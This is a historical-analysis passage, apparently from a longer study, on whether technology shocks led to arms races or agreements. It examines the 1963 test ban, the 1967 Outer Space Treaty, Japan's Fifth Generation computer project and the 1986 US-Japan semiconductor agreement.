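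Khrushchev had been close to the final terms before the crisis. The Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962* quotes his letter of 28 September, which discussed a ban in the same three environments together with a moratorium on underground tests. The 1963 treaty contained no such moratorium, so the remaining gap between the two sides was smaller than the ten months of bargaining suggest. Most likely, the crisis made both leaders want an agreement, the deadlock over inspections ruled out a comprehensive one, and the split with China gave Khrushchev a reason to settle for less.

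### Scoring the case

The case reaches level 2 of negotiation with the hotline and level 3 with the treaty, both within the two-year window. It also counts as racing because the United States increased its spending on nuclear weapons, citing Soviet and Chinese work as a reason. However, most of that increase was a condition of the treaty rather than a direct reaction to the crisis.

The two governments learned different things early and late in the crisis. The photographs mainly revealed a Soviet capability, and the Joint Chiefs responded by recommending an attack. By 26 October Khrushchev was writing about a danger to both countries that neither might be able to stop, and Kennedy wrote in similar terms two days later. These letters came before the agreements, so counting the later part of the crisis as a shared-danger shock is not circular. This shift fits the idea that a shared danger favours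 negotiation.

American intelligence was much clearer than it had been during the missile gap, but the test ban talks give better evidence of how ambiguity affects negotiation. In the same months, the same negotiators agreed to ban the tests they could easily detect and failed to ban those they might mistake for earthquakes. The Cold War rivalry and the memory of Cuba were the same in both cases, so ambiguity probably explains the different outcomes.

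Some people still gained from alarm in 1963. The weapons laboratories wanted to continue testing, and the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep American superiority. Their interests did not prevent an agreement, which counts against the strongest version of the idea that domestic rewards lead to racing. But the treaty was popular, and Kennedy still had to promise its critics more tests and money.

The fourth feature, the lack of a cooperative proposal, did not apply. Officials already knew of both the hotline and the limited test ban before October 1962, and earlier talks had settled so much that the final negotiations took only ten days. Neither proposal had led to an agreement before the crisis, so having one ready was not enough by itself.

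## The space race and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967

The United States and the Soviet Union also proposed keeping weapons out of space years before they agreed on a treaty. Sputnik started the space race in 1957, and both countries were still rushing to reach the moon in January 1967, when they signed the Outer Space Treaty. The treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on the moon.

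### The offers that failed

In August 1957, Western governments proposed a disarmament plan that included developing an inspection system for outer space, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*. The system had yet to be designed. The Soviet Union, which was testing its first intercontinental missile and about to launch Sputnik, did not accept. The West had also declared every part of its plan "inseparable" from the rest, a condition that even friendly governments criticised, as Lay noted in *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*.

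In January 1958, Eisenhower proposed in *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1958) that both countries use space only for peaceful purposes and stop testing missiles there. He reminded the Soviet premier that the United States had offered to give up atomic weapons when no other country had any. But the letter also called for free elections to reunify Germany, self-government for Eastern Europe and an end to the production of nuclear weapons.

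Khrushchev replied in a speech that the Americans wanted "to prohibit that which they do not possess". Eisenhower quoted this in a second *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin* (February 1958) and said that the record disproved it. But Khrushchev had a point, because the proposal, read literally, would have stopped tests of the one major weapon in which the Soviet Union seemed to be ahead and left American bombers and overseas bases alone.

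*Exchange of Visits*, a newspaper report from March 1958, lists a ban on the military use of space among the subjects Bulganin was ready to discuss. But Soviet leaders would not treat space separately from other disarmament issues. They also wanted the United States to close the foreign bases where it kept shorter-range missiles. Western governments thought closing those bases would upset the military balance.

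### Starfish Prime

On 9 July 1962 (8 July in Hawaii), in a test called Starfish Prime, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The armed forces wanted to know how such an explosion would affect missiles, satellites and radio. *The Province of All Mankind* (Buono, 2025), a history of American space diplomacy, describes how the test turned the sky over Hawaii green and then red. It also put out hundreds of streetlamps and cut communications between the United States and Australia for twenty minutes.

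The bomb also released about 10²⁹ electrons (Stassinopoulos, 2015, *The STARFISH Exo-atmospheric, High-altitude Nuclear Weapons Test*). The earth's magnetic field trapped many of them in a new radiation belt, where they damaged the solar cells of passing satellites. Test cells on two American satellites lost about 17 per cent of their output in the 236 days before the explosion and another 22 per cent in the 25 days after it, about twelve times the earlier rate (Wenaas, 1978, *Spacecraft Charging Effects on Satellites Following Starfish Event*). Both satellites stopped transmitting within 36 days of the explosion.

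Estimates of the total damage differ, partly because some count only failures and others count any damage. Wenaas attributes at least four early failures to the test, and Stassinopoulos attributes seven. Porteous (2025), in *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty*, says the test damaged or destroyed eight of the 24 satellites then in orbit. Buono's list includes a British satellite and a Soviet one, so the test harmed an ally and a rival as well as the United States.

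Within a month Kennedy was asking officials whether more tests would endanger the next astronaut or make a flight to the moon impossible. He saw little use in warning the Russians about the electrons and then adding more. Soviet cosmonauts condemned the test, but in October their government exploded two bombs in space. One of them set off a fire that burned down a power plant in Kazakhstan.

The Starfish Prime explosion is less closely connected to the Outer Space Treaty than Porteous claims. It mainly strengthened the case for the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in space. The Outer Space Treaty bans placing nuclear weapons in orbit, where they damage no satellites unless detonated. American officials were already considering such a ban before the explosion. Canada had proposed one in the spring of 1962, and on 26 May Kennedy ordered a committee to study the question.

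### What changed by 1963

Kennedy's committee at first opposed the Canadian idea because it did not provide for inspections. In July Kennedy asked whether the United States had to insist on inspection "on all subjects", and told the committee to consider a simple declaration that each side would check with its own equipment. His officials had their own reason to avoid inspections. Foreigners who examined American spacecraft might learn about the secret spy satellites.

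In September 1962 the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States had no plans to put weapons of mass destruction in orbit. A National Reconnaissance Office document quotes him as saying he could think of "no greater stimulus" for a Soviet programme than an American one. He was applying the reasoning of the spiral model to his own country's weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed, fearing that a ban would let the Soviet Union develop an orbital weapon in secret without worrying that the United States would overtake it.

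Kennedy overruled the chiefs, but when American officials approached Soviet diplomats on 17 October, during the Cuban crisis, the diplomats again brought up foreign bases as a condition. They dropped it only after the test ban treaty. In September 1963, according to Porteous, a Soviet diplomat told Raymond Garthoff of the State Department that his government had been "very wary" of inspections. Garthoff explained that the United States would not ask for any. On 19 September Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, offered to agree to a ban.

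The Soviet Union had also stopped objecting to spy satellites by the summer of 1963. Buono thinks this was partly because its own satellites had become useful, and partly because its leaders saw that secrecy led Americans to overestimate Soviet strength, as it had during the missile gap. This tacit acceptance removed the CIA's fear that Soviet negotiators would try to ban spy satellites along with orbiting bombs.

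On 17 October 1963 the UN General Assembly unanimously called on all countries not to station nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in space. According to a U.S. Department of State account of a meeting nine days earlier, American officials had preferred "weapons of mass destruction" to "nuclear weapons" because somebody, apparently in the Pentagon, wanted to keep the option of orbiting nuclear anti-satellite weapons. Secretary of State Dean Rusk replied that if the United States could not say the phrase covered all nuclear weapons, it had "better not go into the arrangement at all". A second resolution, in December, declared that no country could claim territory in space and that countries were responsible for damage their spacecraft caused.

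### From resolutions to a treaty

The resolutions were not binding. In early 1966 a Soviet spacecraft made the first soft landing on the moon, and American officials worried that people might land there before a treaty prohibited territorial claims. Johnson proposed a treaty on 7 May, and both governments submitted drafts on 16 June.

The negotiators had a model in the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which bans territorial claims, military activity and nuclear tests on the continent and guarantees freedom of research. Eisenhower had suggested in 1960 that governments apply its principles to space. Buono reports that the drafters copied parts of earlier agreements, sometimes word for word. The American ambassador later recalled that the two drafts were 80 per cent the same when talks began in July.

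The hardest disputes concerned access. The United States wanted the right to visit any base on the moon at any time, while the Soviet Union wanted visits to be reciprocal and arranged in advance. The Soviet Union also demanded that any country hosting a satellite-tracking station for one party offer the same access to the other parties. The United States eventually accepted the Soviet terms for visits, and the Soviet Union dropped its demand about tracking stations. The United States also accepted the wider scope of the Soviet draft, which covered all of space, not only the moon and planets.

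Poorer countries influenced the text as well. The preamble contained a promise that space activities would benefit every country, and Brazil insisted on moving it into the first article. India wanted to ban conventional weapons in space too, but did not succeed. The US Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 0 in April 1967, and it came into force on 10 October.

### What the treaty bans and permits

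Article IV contains the limits on weapons. Its first paragraph applies everywhere in space, but its second applies only to the moon and other celestial bodies.

| Activity | In orbit or elsewhere in open space | On the moon and other celestial bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Stationing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction | Banned | Banned |
| Testing conventional weapons | Not banned | Banned |
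| Military bases and manoeuvres | Not banned | Banned |
| Using soldiers for peaceful research | Not banned | Expressly permitted |
| Spy satellites | Not banned | – |
| Nuclear missiles that pass through space on the way to a target | Not banned | – |

Article IV does not stop a country from designing or building an orbital bomb on the ground. It also does not ban most anti-satellite weapons, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security* points out.

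The other main duties are these:

- No country may claim territory in space, whether by occupation or any other means (Article II).
- Countries must help astronauts in distress and return them promptly (Article V).
- Governments are responsible for what their private companies do in space, and must authorise and supervise them (Article VI).
- A country that launches an object is liable for the damage it does to others (Article VII).
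- A country that expects its experiment to interfere harmfully with others' activities must consult them first (Article IX).
- Bases and vehicles on the moon must be open to visitors from other parties, on a reciprocal basis and with reasonable notice (Article XII).

Article IX would have applied to explosions like Starfish Prime if the test ban had not already prohibited them. The visits allowed by Article XII do not extend to satellites, so nobody has a right to check whether a satellite carries a bomb. A country may also leave the treaty on a year's notice.

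### The fractional orbital bombardment system

The Soviet Union was already testing a weapon that came close to the limits of Article IV. The fractional orbital bombardment system was a large missile designed to put a warhead into a low orbit and then slow it down so that it fell on its target before completing an orbit. It could fly at an altitude of about 125 miles, compared with 600 miles or more for an ordinary intercontinental missile, and could approach the United States from the south, where there were no early-warning radars. Its first fully successful test came two days before the treaty was signed.

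Robert McNamara, still defence secretary, announced the weapon in November 1967 and said it did not break the treaty because it did not complete an orbit. Some officials at NASA and the State Department disagreed. A few months later, the Harvard Crimson's *Nuclear Weapons and Outer Space* accepted McNamara's reading but described the treaty as "already crumbling".

McNamara's argument is weak as a reading of the text, since Article IV prohibits placing nuclear weapons "in orbit" and does not mention a full circuit. A better defence is that the missiles carried no nuclear warheads when the Soviets tested them, so no nuclear weapon entered orbit. This defence would not cover launching an armed missile in a war.

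The United States had little reason to press the point. McNamara considered the weapon less accurate than ordinary missiles, and American engineers were about to deploy a radar that could detect it. National Security Council staff feared that accusations they could not prove would damage the treaty. The Soviet Union stopped testing the system in 1971, but a 1991 Russian military report attributed the slowdown to the lack of an effective American missile defence for the weapon to evade. The treaty therefore deserves little credit for ending the programme, but it survived, and the United States did not respond with its own orbital bomb.

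### Racing under the treaty

The moon race continued throughout the negotiations. In September 1962, a week after Gilpatric's speech, Kennedy told a crowd in Houston that the United States should lead in space. He later suggested a joint moon landing, but it never happened. In 1966, while diplomats bargained over visits to moon bases, American astronauts practised docking and working outside their spacecraft, and a Soviet probe became the first to orbit the moon. On the day of the signing, a fire during a launch rehearsal killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. American astronauts did not fly again for twenty months, but two of them landed on the moon in July 1969.

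Military programmes continued too. In August 1963, the month of the test ban, Kennedy gave top priority to an air force project for destroying satellites with nuclear-armed missiles. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told senators in 1967 that the Outer Space Treaty would probably double military work in space, because the United States would have to watch for violations and prepare for the weapons it still allowed.

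The moon race may have helped bring about the treaty. Neither government could be sure of landing first, so each had reason to fear that the other would claim territory. The treaty banned such claims, which reduced what the winner could gain. But it did not affect the prestige of winning, which was most of what both sides were racing for.

### Did the treaty ban only what nobody wanted?

Critics said at the time that the treaty banned things of little military value. The *Chicago Tribune* saw nothing to gain from a military base on the moon, and the historian Walter McDougall later called the treaty "all show and no substance" as a way of keeping space peaceful. The technical evidence mostly supports the critics on orbiting bombs, which would have been less accurate and more expensive than missiles on land or in submarines. As early as 1958, the Pentagon's Donald Quarles forbade the air force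 to plan for such weapons.

But some people did want orbital weapons. The air force studied several, and in 1962 the Joint Chiefs thought they might soon compete with ordinary missiles. The Soviet Union spent years working on a similar weapon. American restraint was also conditional. A 1963 planning paper published by the U.S. Department of State recommended keeping weapons of mass destruction out of orbit "so long as the USSR refrains". A government that expects to build an unattractive weapon if its rival does can benefit from a ban, because the ban makes it less likely that either will go first.

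The treaty's effect is hard to judge, since both countries had kept nuclear weapons out of orbit for a decade without it. It probably helped mainly by making this restraint harder to abandon when technology or leaders changed. In 2024 the White House said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to attack satellites, which Vladimir Putin denied. Putting such a weapon in orbit would break Article IV. But the treaty gives other countries no way to check for one, and a single small nuclear explosion could now disable most satellites in low orbit.

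### Scoring the case

The case counts as racing because of the moon programme and the anti-satellite project. If the two-year window starts with Starfish Prime, the 1963 resolutions fall within it and reach level 2 of negotiation. The treaty reaches level 3 but came well after the window closed, whether the window starts in 1957 or 1962. The test ban limited activities in space within two years of Starfish Prime, but it already belongs to the Cuban case, so counting it again would exaggerate the evidence.

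The first feature fits the broad pattern, since offers made after a capability shock failed and agreements followed Starfish Prime, an explosion that harmed both sides. But the Soviet Union rejected a ban three months after the explosion and accepted one soon after the test ban treaty, so the wider improvement in relations explains the timing better than the damaged satellites do.

American tracking stations could detect objects in orbit but could not tell whether one carried a bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the treaty anyway, which counts against the idea that ambiguous intelligence leads to racing. They could accept the risk because a little cheating would not matter much. Cyrus Vance, the deputy defence secretary, told senators that a few hidden bombs would not be a significant threat. As in the earlier game, a state needs less trust to hold back when it would lose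 little if the other side cheated.

Some groups at home, especially the air force, still benefited from alarm. But the treaty threatened no large existing programme, and Kennedy's plan for a moon landing gave him a political reason to keep radiation out of space. Johnson's officials also wanted to show that they could work with Moscow despite the war in Vietnam.

A cooperative proposal existed from 1958, and by 1960 it had the Antarctic Treaty as a model. It made no progress while each government tied it to demands about Germany, foreign bases or general disarmament. The two sides agreed to the ban once they were willing to negotiate it separately from those issues, as they had with the hotline.

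## Japan's Fifth Generation computers and the 1986 Semiconductor Agreement

In the 1980s the United States faced two technology shocks from Japan, an ally it had promised to defend. In 1981 the Japanese government announced a ten-year project to build intelligent computers, and by the middle of the decade Japanese companies had taken most of the world market for memory chips. American and European governments responded to the computer project by starting their own research programmes. The United States responded to the loss of the chip market mainly by negotiating the 1986 agreement, which Japan accepted to avoid trade penalties.

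### The machine Japan planned

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) announced the Fifth Generation project at a conference in October 1981, according to *Introduction to the fifth generation*. Engineers usually counted four earlier generations of computers, built in turn from vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and microprocessors. The fifth would have many processors working in parallel. It would also reason, understand speech and pictures, and converse in ordinary language.

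ICOT, the institute that ran the project, opened in April 1982 with about 40 researchers. All were under 35 except the director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, and most were on loan for three years from eight electronics companies. Some of these companies expected the project to become an international embarrassment and had sent people only because MITI pressed them to.

ICOT designed its machines for logic programming, in which a program consists of facts and rules and the computer answers a question by looking for a proof. Suppose a program contains the facts that Ann is Ben's parent and that Ben is Cara's parent, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. To find Cara's grandparent, the computer applies the rule to the two facts and arrives at Ann. Each such step is a logical inference. A large program can have many possible routes to a proof, and different processors can try them at the same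 time. ICOT aimed for 100 million inferences a second, when existing logic machines managed about 10,000.

Reasoning programs are hard to divide among processors because many of their tasks emerge only as they run, whereas a numerical calculation can be divided before it starts. Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office at DARPA, the Pentagon research agency founded as ARPA after Sputnik, pointed out this problem in 1983. He still promised 100 million inferences a second by 1990 in his draft plan.

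MITI wanted foreigners to take part in the project. The German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel gave one of the six invited lectures at the 1981 conference, and Japan invited Britain to join. Foreigners often accused Japanese researchers of copying, so the ministry hoped to show that they could do original work and share it.

### How the alarm spread

The Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck did the most to alarm Americans about the project, publishing a book about it in 1983. In a magazine extract, *The fifth generation* (Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1984), they reported that the Japanese government planned to spend about $450 million over ten years and expected companies to match or double that. They argued that superiority in "knowledge technology" would give its owner an unequivocal advantage in business or war. The United States had no plan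 to compete, and they urged it to make one immediately.

Their description of ICOT was less frightening than their conclusions. When they visited in August 1982, the researchers sat at long tables in one room. The only computers were a couple of Apple IIs, two or three minicomputers and four terminals connected to a larger machine elsewhere. The visitors thought most American graduate students would look down on these facilities.

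John McCarthy, another leading AI researcher, was more sceptical. In *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), he complained of "apocalyptic language" suggesting that only one country's computer industry could survive. He expected ICOT to build parallel logic machines, which he considered straightforward engineering. But he doubted that it could give computers common sense in ten years, because that required discoveries nobody could schedule. When he asked at ICOT who was working on common sense, he was told "no-one". He also observed that Western computer scientists were using the project to spur on their own governments.

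Feigenbaum had something to gain from the alarm, since DARPA had long paid for his research. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of the agency's response to Japan, reports that he told a House committee that "the era of reasoning machines is inevitable" and recommended DARPA as one of the institutions that could meet the Japanese challenge. Other computer scientists called him "chicken little", but he seems to have believed his warnings, and Congress took them seriously.

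### The programmes that followed

DARPA ran the largest American response. Its plan, *Strategic Computing* (28 October 1983), proposed spending about $600 million over five years, starting with $50 million in 1984. The agency chose three applications to interest the armed services: a driverless reconnaissance vehicle, a computer assistant for pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage battles. For the vehicle, it wanted software that could apply about 7,000 rules a second, compared with 50 to 100 for existing systems.

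Roland and Shiman show that the argument about Japanese competition did more than any other to win Congress's support for DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, even though the plan's summary presents the programme as an answer to military problems and does not mention Japan. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, told DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat and should spend much more than $50 million in the first year.

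Cooper and Kahn did not believe in the threat themselves. Both had visited Japan and concluded that its researchers were far behind the Americans and taking the wrong approach. Cooper later admitted, "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," and said he had gone to Japan specifically to gather material for this argument. On 8 December 1983, President Reagan signed the bill that funded the programme.

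This is a clearer case of threat inflation than the missile gap, because Cooper encouraged an alarm that he knew the evidence did not support. It is less clear that Japan caused the programme. Kahn had a draft by September 1982, almost a year after the Japanese announcement but before the book appeared. Japan's project may have given him the idea, or it may only have helped him get funding.

In January 1983 a group of American companies organised their own response by founding the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) to do joint research, partly in imitation of the Japanese. By 1985 it had 21 members and a research budget of nearly $70 million. Companies that cooperate on research risk being sued for restricting competition, so in 1984 Congress cut the liability of such ventures to a third of the usual level.

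Britain's programme took its name from John Alvey, who led the committee that proposed it. According to Hansard (1983), the record of the British Parliament, the government announced on 28 April that it would support £350 million of research over five years. It would pay for all of the £50 million of university work and half of the £300 million of company work, or £200 million in total. *Policy-making in information technology* (Keliher, 1987) examines why a government that wanted the state to withdraw from the market would fund such a programme. One reason was that the computer industry had asked for it.

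Lord Trefgarne, speaking for the government, told the House of Lords that Japan was making a major national effort and that it was "necessary for us to respond". He had no reliable figures for Japanese spending beyond those in the committee's report, but was sure it was "fairly substantial". The opposition parties accused the government of being slow and stingy. Lord Avebury, a Liberal, pointed out that the committee had also suggested cooperating with Japan on specific projects. Trefgarne replied that the government had not ruled this out, but that it was "not envisaged under the present proposals".

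The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, approved its ESPRIT programme on 28 February 1984. The programme was to cost 1,500 million ECU over five years, with half coming from the Community (Hansard, 1984). The ECU was an accounting currency that the euro later replaced. Every project had to include companies from at least two member states, according to CORDIS's *European programme (EEC) for research and development in information technologies (ESPRIT), 1984-1988*.

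| Programme | Start | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 1982 | About ¥54 billion over 11 years |
| MCC (American companies) | January 1983 | Research budget of nearly $70 million by 1985 |
| Alvey (Britain) | Announced April 1983 | £350 million over five years, of which £200 million was public money |
| Strategic Computing (US) | Approved December 1983 | About $1 billion over ten years |
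| ESPRIT (European Community) | Approved February 1984 | 1,500 million ECU over five years, half from the Community |

The Japanese project was smaller than some of the programmes it helped to justify. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, put its final cost at about $417 million, less than half of what DARPA spent.

Bibel's *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992) called MCC, Alvey and ESPRIT a direct consequence of the Japanese project. That is fair for Alvey, which the University of Manchester's *To every thing there is a season* (2018) also describes as a response to Japan. It is probably too strong for ESPRIT, which covered office systems and factory automation as well as intelligent computers and aimed to get European companies to work together.

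### What the programmes had achieved by the early 1990s

ICOT built five parallel machines, the largest with 512 processors, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*. Tech Monitor reported that the plan for the project's last stage had been a machine with 1,000 processors that could interpret human speech.

In his 1992 evaluation, Bibel reported that ICOT had reached its target of 100 million inferences a second. He judged the project an outstanding success as basic research, although he had worked with ICOT's scientists for years and acknowledged that he might be biased. He also estimated that its economic effect so far was "probably close to zero". One reason was that rapid improvements in ordinary computers had cancelled out much of the advantage of specialised ones.

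*Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, a more critical review, blamed a plan that fixed goals and hardware too far in advance for basic research. Both reviews found that the project had brought Japanese researchers into much closer contact with foreign colleagues. Watkins, drawing on a June 1992 *New York Times* article, adds that the project trained hundreds and perhaps thousands of engineers.

The American programme also failed to produce the intelligent machines it had promised. Frederick Brooks, a computer scientist on a Pentagon advisory panel, warned in 1984 that it might waste "a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems not ready to be solved. In *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's history, Gwern describes the results as mixed and suggests that Brooks was right about many of the goals. McCarthy's forecast was also accurate. By the early 1990s logic machines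 existed, but no country had a computer with common sense, so nobody had won the race.

For the Fifth Generation project's final stage, which began in 1989, MITI offered Japanese and foreign companies free access to the patents, and by 1992 it had decided to release all the software without charge. These decisions count against the claim that Japan wanted the technology for itself. But the technology had little commercial value by then, so they are weaker evidence of what MITI intended in 1981.

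### The loss of the memory-chip market

Japan's success in memory chips was much easier to measure. The dispute centred on dynamic random-access memories (DRAMs), the standard chips computers use to store data while they work. *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict* (Irwin, 1996) reports that the American share of the DRAM market fell from 70 to 20 per cent between 1978 and 1986, while the Japanese share rose from under 30 to about 75 per cent.

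The worst losses came in 1985, when demand for computers fell, prices collapsed and the market for memory chips shrank by 60 per cent. All the American companies that made DRAMs for sale to others stopped making them, except Texas Instruments and Micron, a small firm in Idaho. American chipmakers blamed dumping, the practice of selling abroad at unfairly low prices, often below cost.

Nobody disputed the losses, but it was less certain that Japan was at fault. Irwin, an economist who worked for Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers during the dispute, notes that Japanese companies also lost money and laid off workers in 1985. About three-quarters of the fall in American chipmakers' revenue that year came from weaker demand, and a quarter from lost market share. He attributes the longer decline partly to a strong dollar, expensive capital and American quality problems.

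American anti-dumping law let chipmakers ask for duties on imports sold too cheaply, and Micron did so in June 1985. IBM and similar companies had kept the industry's association from filing a complaint. They made chips but also bought them in large quantities, and did not want higher prices. Micron, whose sales were only 0.2 per cent of IBM's, did not belong to the association. Intel and two other firms filed their own complaint in September about another type of chip. In December the Commerce Department took the unusual step of opening a case itself, covering newer DRAMs.

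The American chip industry also turned to Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the president to retaliate against foreign practices that unfairly restrict American trade. In June 1985 the industry's association filed a petition about access to the Japanese market. American companies made over 83 per cent of chip sales in the United States and 55 per cent in Europe, but only 11 per cent in Japan. The association had no direct proof that the Japanese government was keeping them out. The sales figures in its pie charts could also have a simpler explanation, that buyers in each country favoured their own suppliers.

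An attempt to bring such a case in 1982 had failed. By 1985 the United States had a huge trade deficit, and the administration wanted to show Congress it was being tough on Japan. No major interest group opposed the petition, and the administration took up the case.

### The 1986 agreement

Almost nobody wanted the anti-dumping duties. American computer makers would have had to pay more for chips than their foreign competitors, and American chipmakers would still have faced cheap Japanese chips in the rest of the world. Japanese companies preferred to limit their own exports, because they would then collect the higher prices instead of paying a tax to the American government. The two governments therefore had good reason to settle before the duties took effect.

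The United States and Japan signed the agreement on 2 September 1986. Each quarter the Commerce Department would calculate a minimum price for each Japanese chipmaker, based on its costs, and Japan would stop the company from selling below that price in the United States. Japan also agreed, in vaguer terms, to prevent dumping in other countries.

The provision on access to the Japanese market was in a confidential letter, *The U.S.-Japan Agreement of 1986 on Semiconductor Products, Side Letter* (1986). In it, the Japanese government recognised the American industry's "expectation" that foreign companies would have slightly more than 20 per cent of the Japanese market within five years. It considered that this "can be realized", but added that success depended on competition and on the efforts of both sellers and buyers. The Americans could therefore read as a promise what the Japanese could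 read as a forecast.

MITI had little legal power to carry out the agreement. It could ask companies to make fewer chips and buy more foreign ones, but it could not compel them, and at first many did not comply. American officials had paid little attention to this problem. In April 1987 Reagan put 100 per cent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese imports, partly because he feared how Congress would react to another failed trade agreement. Irwin cites reports that MITI was secretly pleased, since the tariffs gave Japanese companies a reason to follow its directions.

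In 1987 the United States also began SEMATECH, a research consortium that American chipmakers and DARPA funded together to slow or reverse the growth of Japan's market share. Unlike Strategic Computing, SEMATECH responded to a loss that had already happened, but it shows that the United States kept racing after it signed the agreement.

### Who gained and who lost

The price floors helped the Japanese chipmakers they were supposed to restrain. The chipmakers cut production, prices rose and, by some reports, the companies made $1.2 billion in profit on a single type of DRAM in 1988. *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* (Baldwin, 1994) estimates that Japanese companies made about 90 per cent of the chips that earned these extra profits, and concludes that the floors harmed American industry more than Japanese industry. The floors did not apply inside Japan, so Japanese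 computer makers could buy chips more cheaply than their foreign rivals.

Texas Instruments and Micron gained too, and Micron's sales grew sixfold between 1986 and 1988. South Korean companies, which the agreement did not cover, also gained, and they entered the market faster because prices were high. But the American companies that had abandoned DRAMs did not return. Irwin roughly estimates that the agreement created about 2,300 jobs in chipmaking and eliminated about as many in computer manufacturing.

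Computer buyers paid for much of this. Reason's *When the Chips Are Down* cites an estimate by the economist Kenneth Flamm that higher chip prices added more than $100 to the cost of a $600 computer. Some of that increase probably came from recovering demand rather than the agreement.

American computer makers organised against the price floors, and the two governments dropped them when they renewed the agreement in 1991. The provision on dumping in other countries had already ended, after a panel under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main treaty on world trade, ruled against it in 1988. Only the provision on access to the Japanese market remained, with its deadline moved to the end of 1992.

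The foreign share of the Japanese chip market reached 20.2 per cent in the last quarter of 1992, which surprised almost everyone. Irwin thinks the likely reasons were pressure from MITI and a greater effort by American companies to sell in Japan. He gives the agreement little credit for the wider recovery of the American chip industry, which he attributes mainly to the industry's move from memory into microprocessors and other specialised chips. His finding about the 20 per cent share is more believable because it does not help his case against trade targets.

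### Why only the chip dispute led to a bargain

The harm from Japanese chips was measurable, so negotiators could write prices and market shares into an agreement and check them every quarter. The Fifth Generation project, by contrast, had no product in 1983 and had taken no sales from anyone. An American negotiator could hardly have asked Japan to stop researching logic programming, especially since the idea had come from Europe and the United States was doing similar work.

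Trade law also turned the chipmakers' complaints into a negotiation with a deadline. Once Micron filed its case, officials had to investigate, and duties would follow if they found dumping. The procedure continued even though some members of the administration doubted the case against Japan. No such procedure existed for a rival's research project, so people alarmed by the Fifth Generation project had to ask for funding, which was easiest to get for research of their own.

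The United States could also hurt Japan without much risk. Japanese companies depended heavily on American customers, and Japan relied on the United States for its defence, so it could not easily respond as the Soviet Union might have. *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*, Irwin's longer study of the dispute, says the United States "forced" Japan to accept the agreement. This kind of leverage may not work for long. *The 1991 U.S. Japan Semiconductor Agreement*, Bartl's law article from the time of the renewal, argued that sanctions would by then have only a limited effect on Japan. The United States had even less leverage over China when it restricted sales of advanced chips there in 2022.

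The United States had the same leverage over Japan in 1983 and did not use it against the Fifth Generation project, so leverage alone would not have produced the 1986 agreement.

### Coercion and shared danger

The 1986 chip agreement and the 1963 test ban treaty both set binding limits, but governments accepted them for different reasons. A shared danger, as with the test ban, gives both sides a reason to hold back. A threat makes refusal worse only for the threatened side, and only because the other side has chosen to carry it out. Japan accepted the chip agreement because it feared American duties, not because it thought cheap memory chips would harm everyone.

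One way to tell the two kinds of agreement apart is to ask whether both governments would still want it if neither could punish the other for refusing. The United States and the Soviet Union probably would have wanted the test ban, since both benefited from less fallout. Japan would probably have refused the chip agreement. Tech Monitor reported that the Japanese were "dead against an extension" in the months before the 1991 renewal.

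The difference is only partial. Japanese chipmakers had also suffered from the price collapse of 1985, and they profited when prices rose. In that respect the agreement worked somewhat like a cartel, with producers competing less on price and buyers paying more. It also did not limit how advanced Japanese chips could become, and the extra profits could pay for more research.

### Scoring the two shocks

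The Fifth Generation project counts as a case of racing. Britain acted within two years of the announcement, and the American and European programmes followed within two and a half. There were later friendly contacts, including visits between Alvey's and ICOT's managers (Hansard 1985), but these were not talks about limiting or managing the technology.

The chip dispute reaches level 3 of negotiation because Japan accepted price floors within two years of the 1985 slump. It also counts as racing because of SEMATECH. The 1985 starting point is debatable, since Japan's market share had been growing for years, but the slump made the loss feel sudden.

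Both events were capability shocks, so the chip agreement counts against the idea that such shocks lead only to racing. A government with enough leverage can sometimes bargain over a rival's capability even without a shared danger. This exception may not apply much beyond trade disputes between allies.

Ambiguous intelligence explains the British programme better than the American one. The British government committed £200 million with only a rough idea of what Japan was spending. Ambiguity does little to explain the American programme, because Cooper and Kahn had seen the Japanese work, thought it was behind, and still asked for the money.

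Alarm about Japan brought computer scientists new research money and chipmakers protection from cheap imports, so domestic rewards can push a government towards a bargain as well as a race. The outcome seems to have depended partly on what the alarmed group wanted, and chipmakers could gain more quickly from higher prices than from research.

Japan had invited foreigners to join the Fifth Generation project before the race began, and the Alvey committee had proposed working with Japan on specific topics. Neither offer was a worked-out plan, so the fourth feature was still present. But the British government did not try to develop the offers into a plan, and DARPA had more to gain from describing Japan as an enemy than from working with it. Nobody had a finished agreement in the chip dispute either, but the two governments wrote one in about a year, with penalties to follow if they failed.

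## The 1983 war scare, nuclear winter and Reagan's turn to arms control

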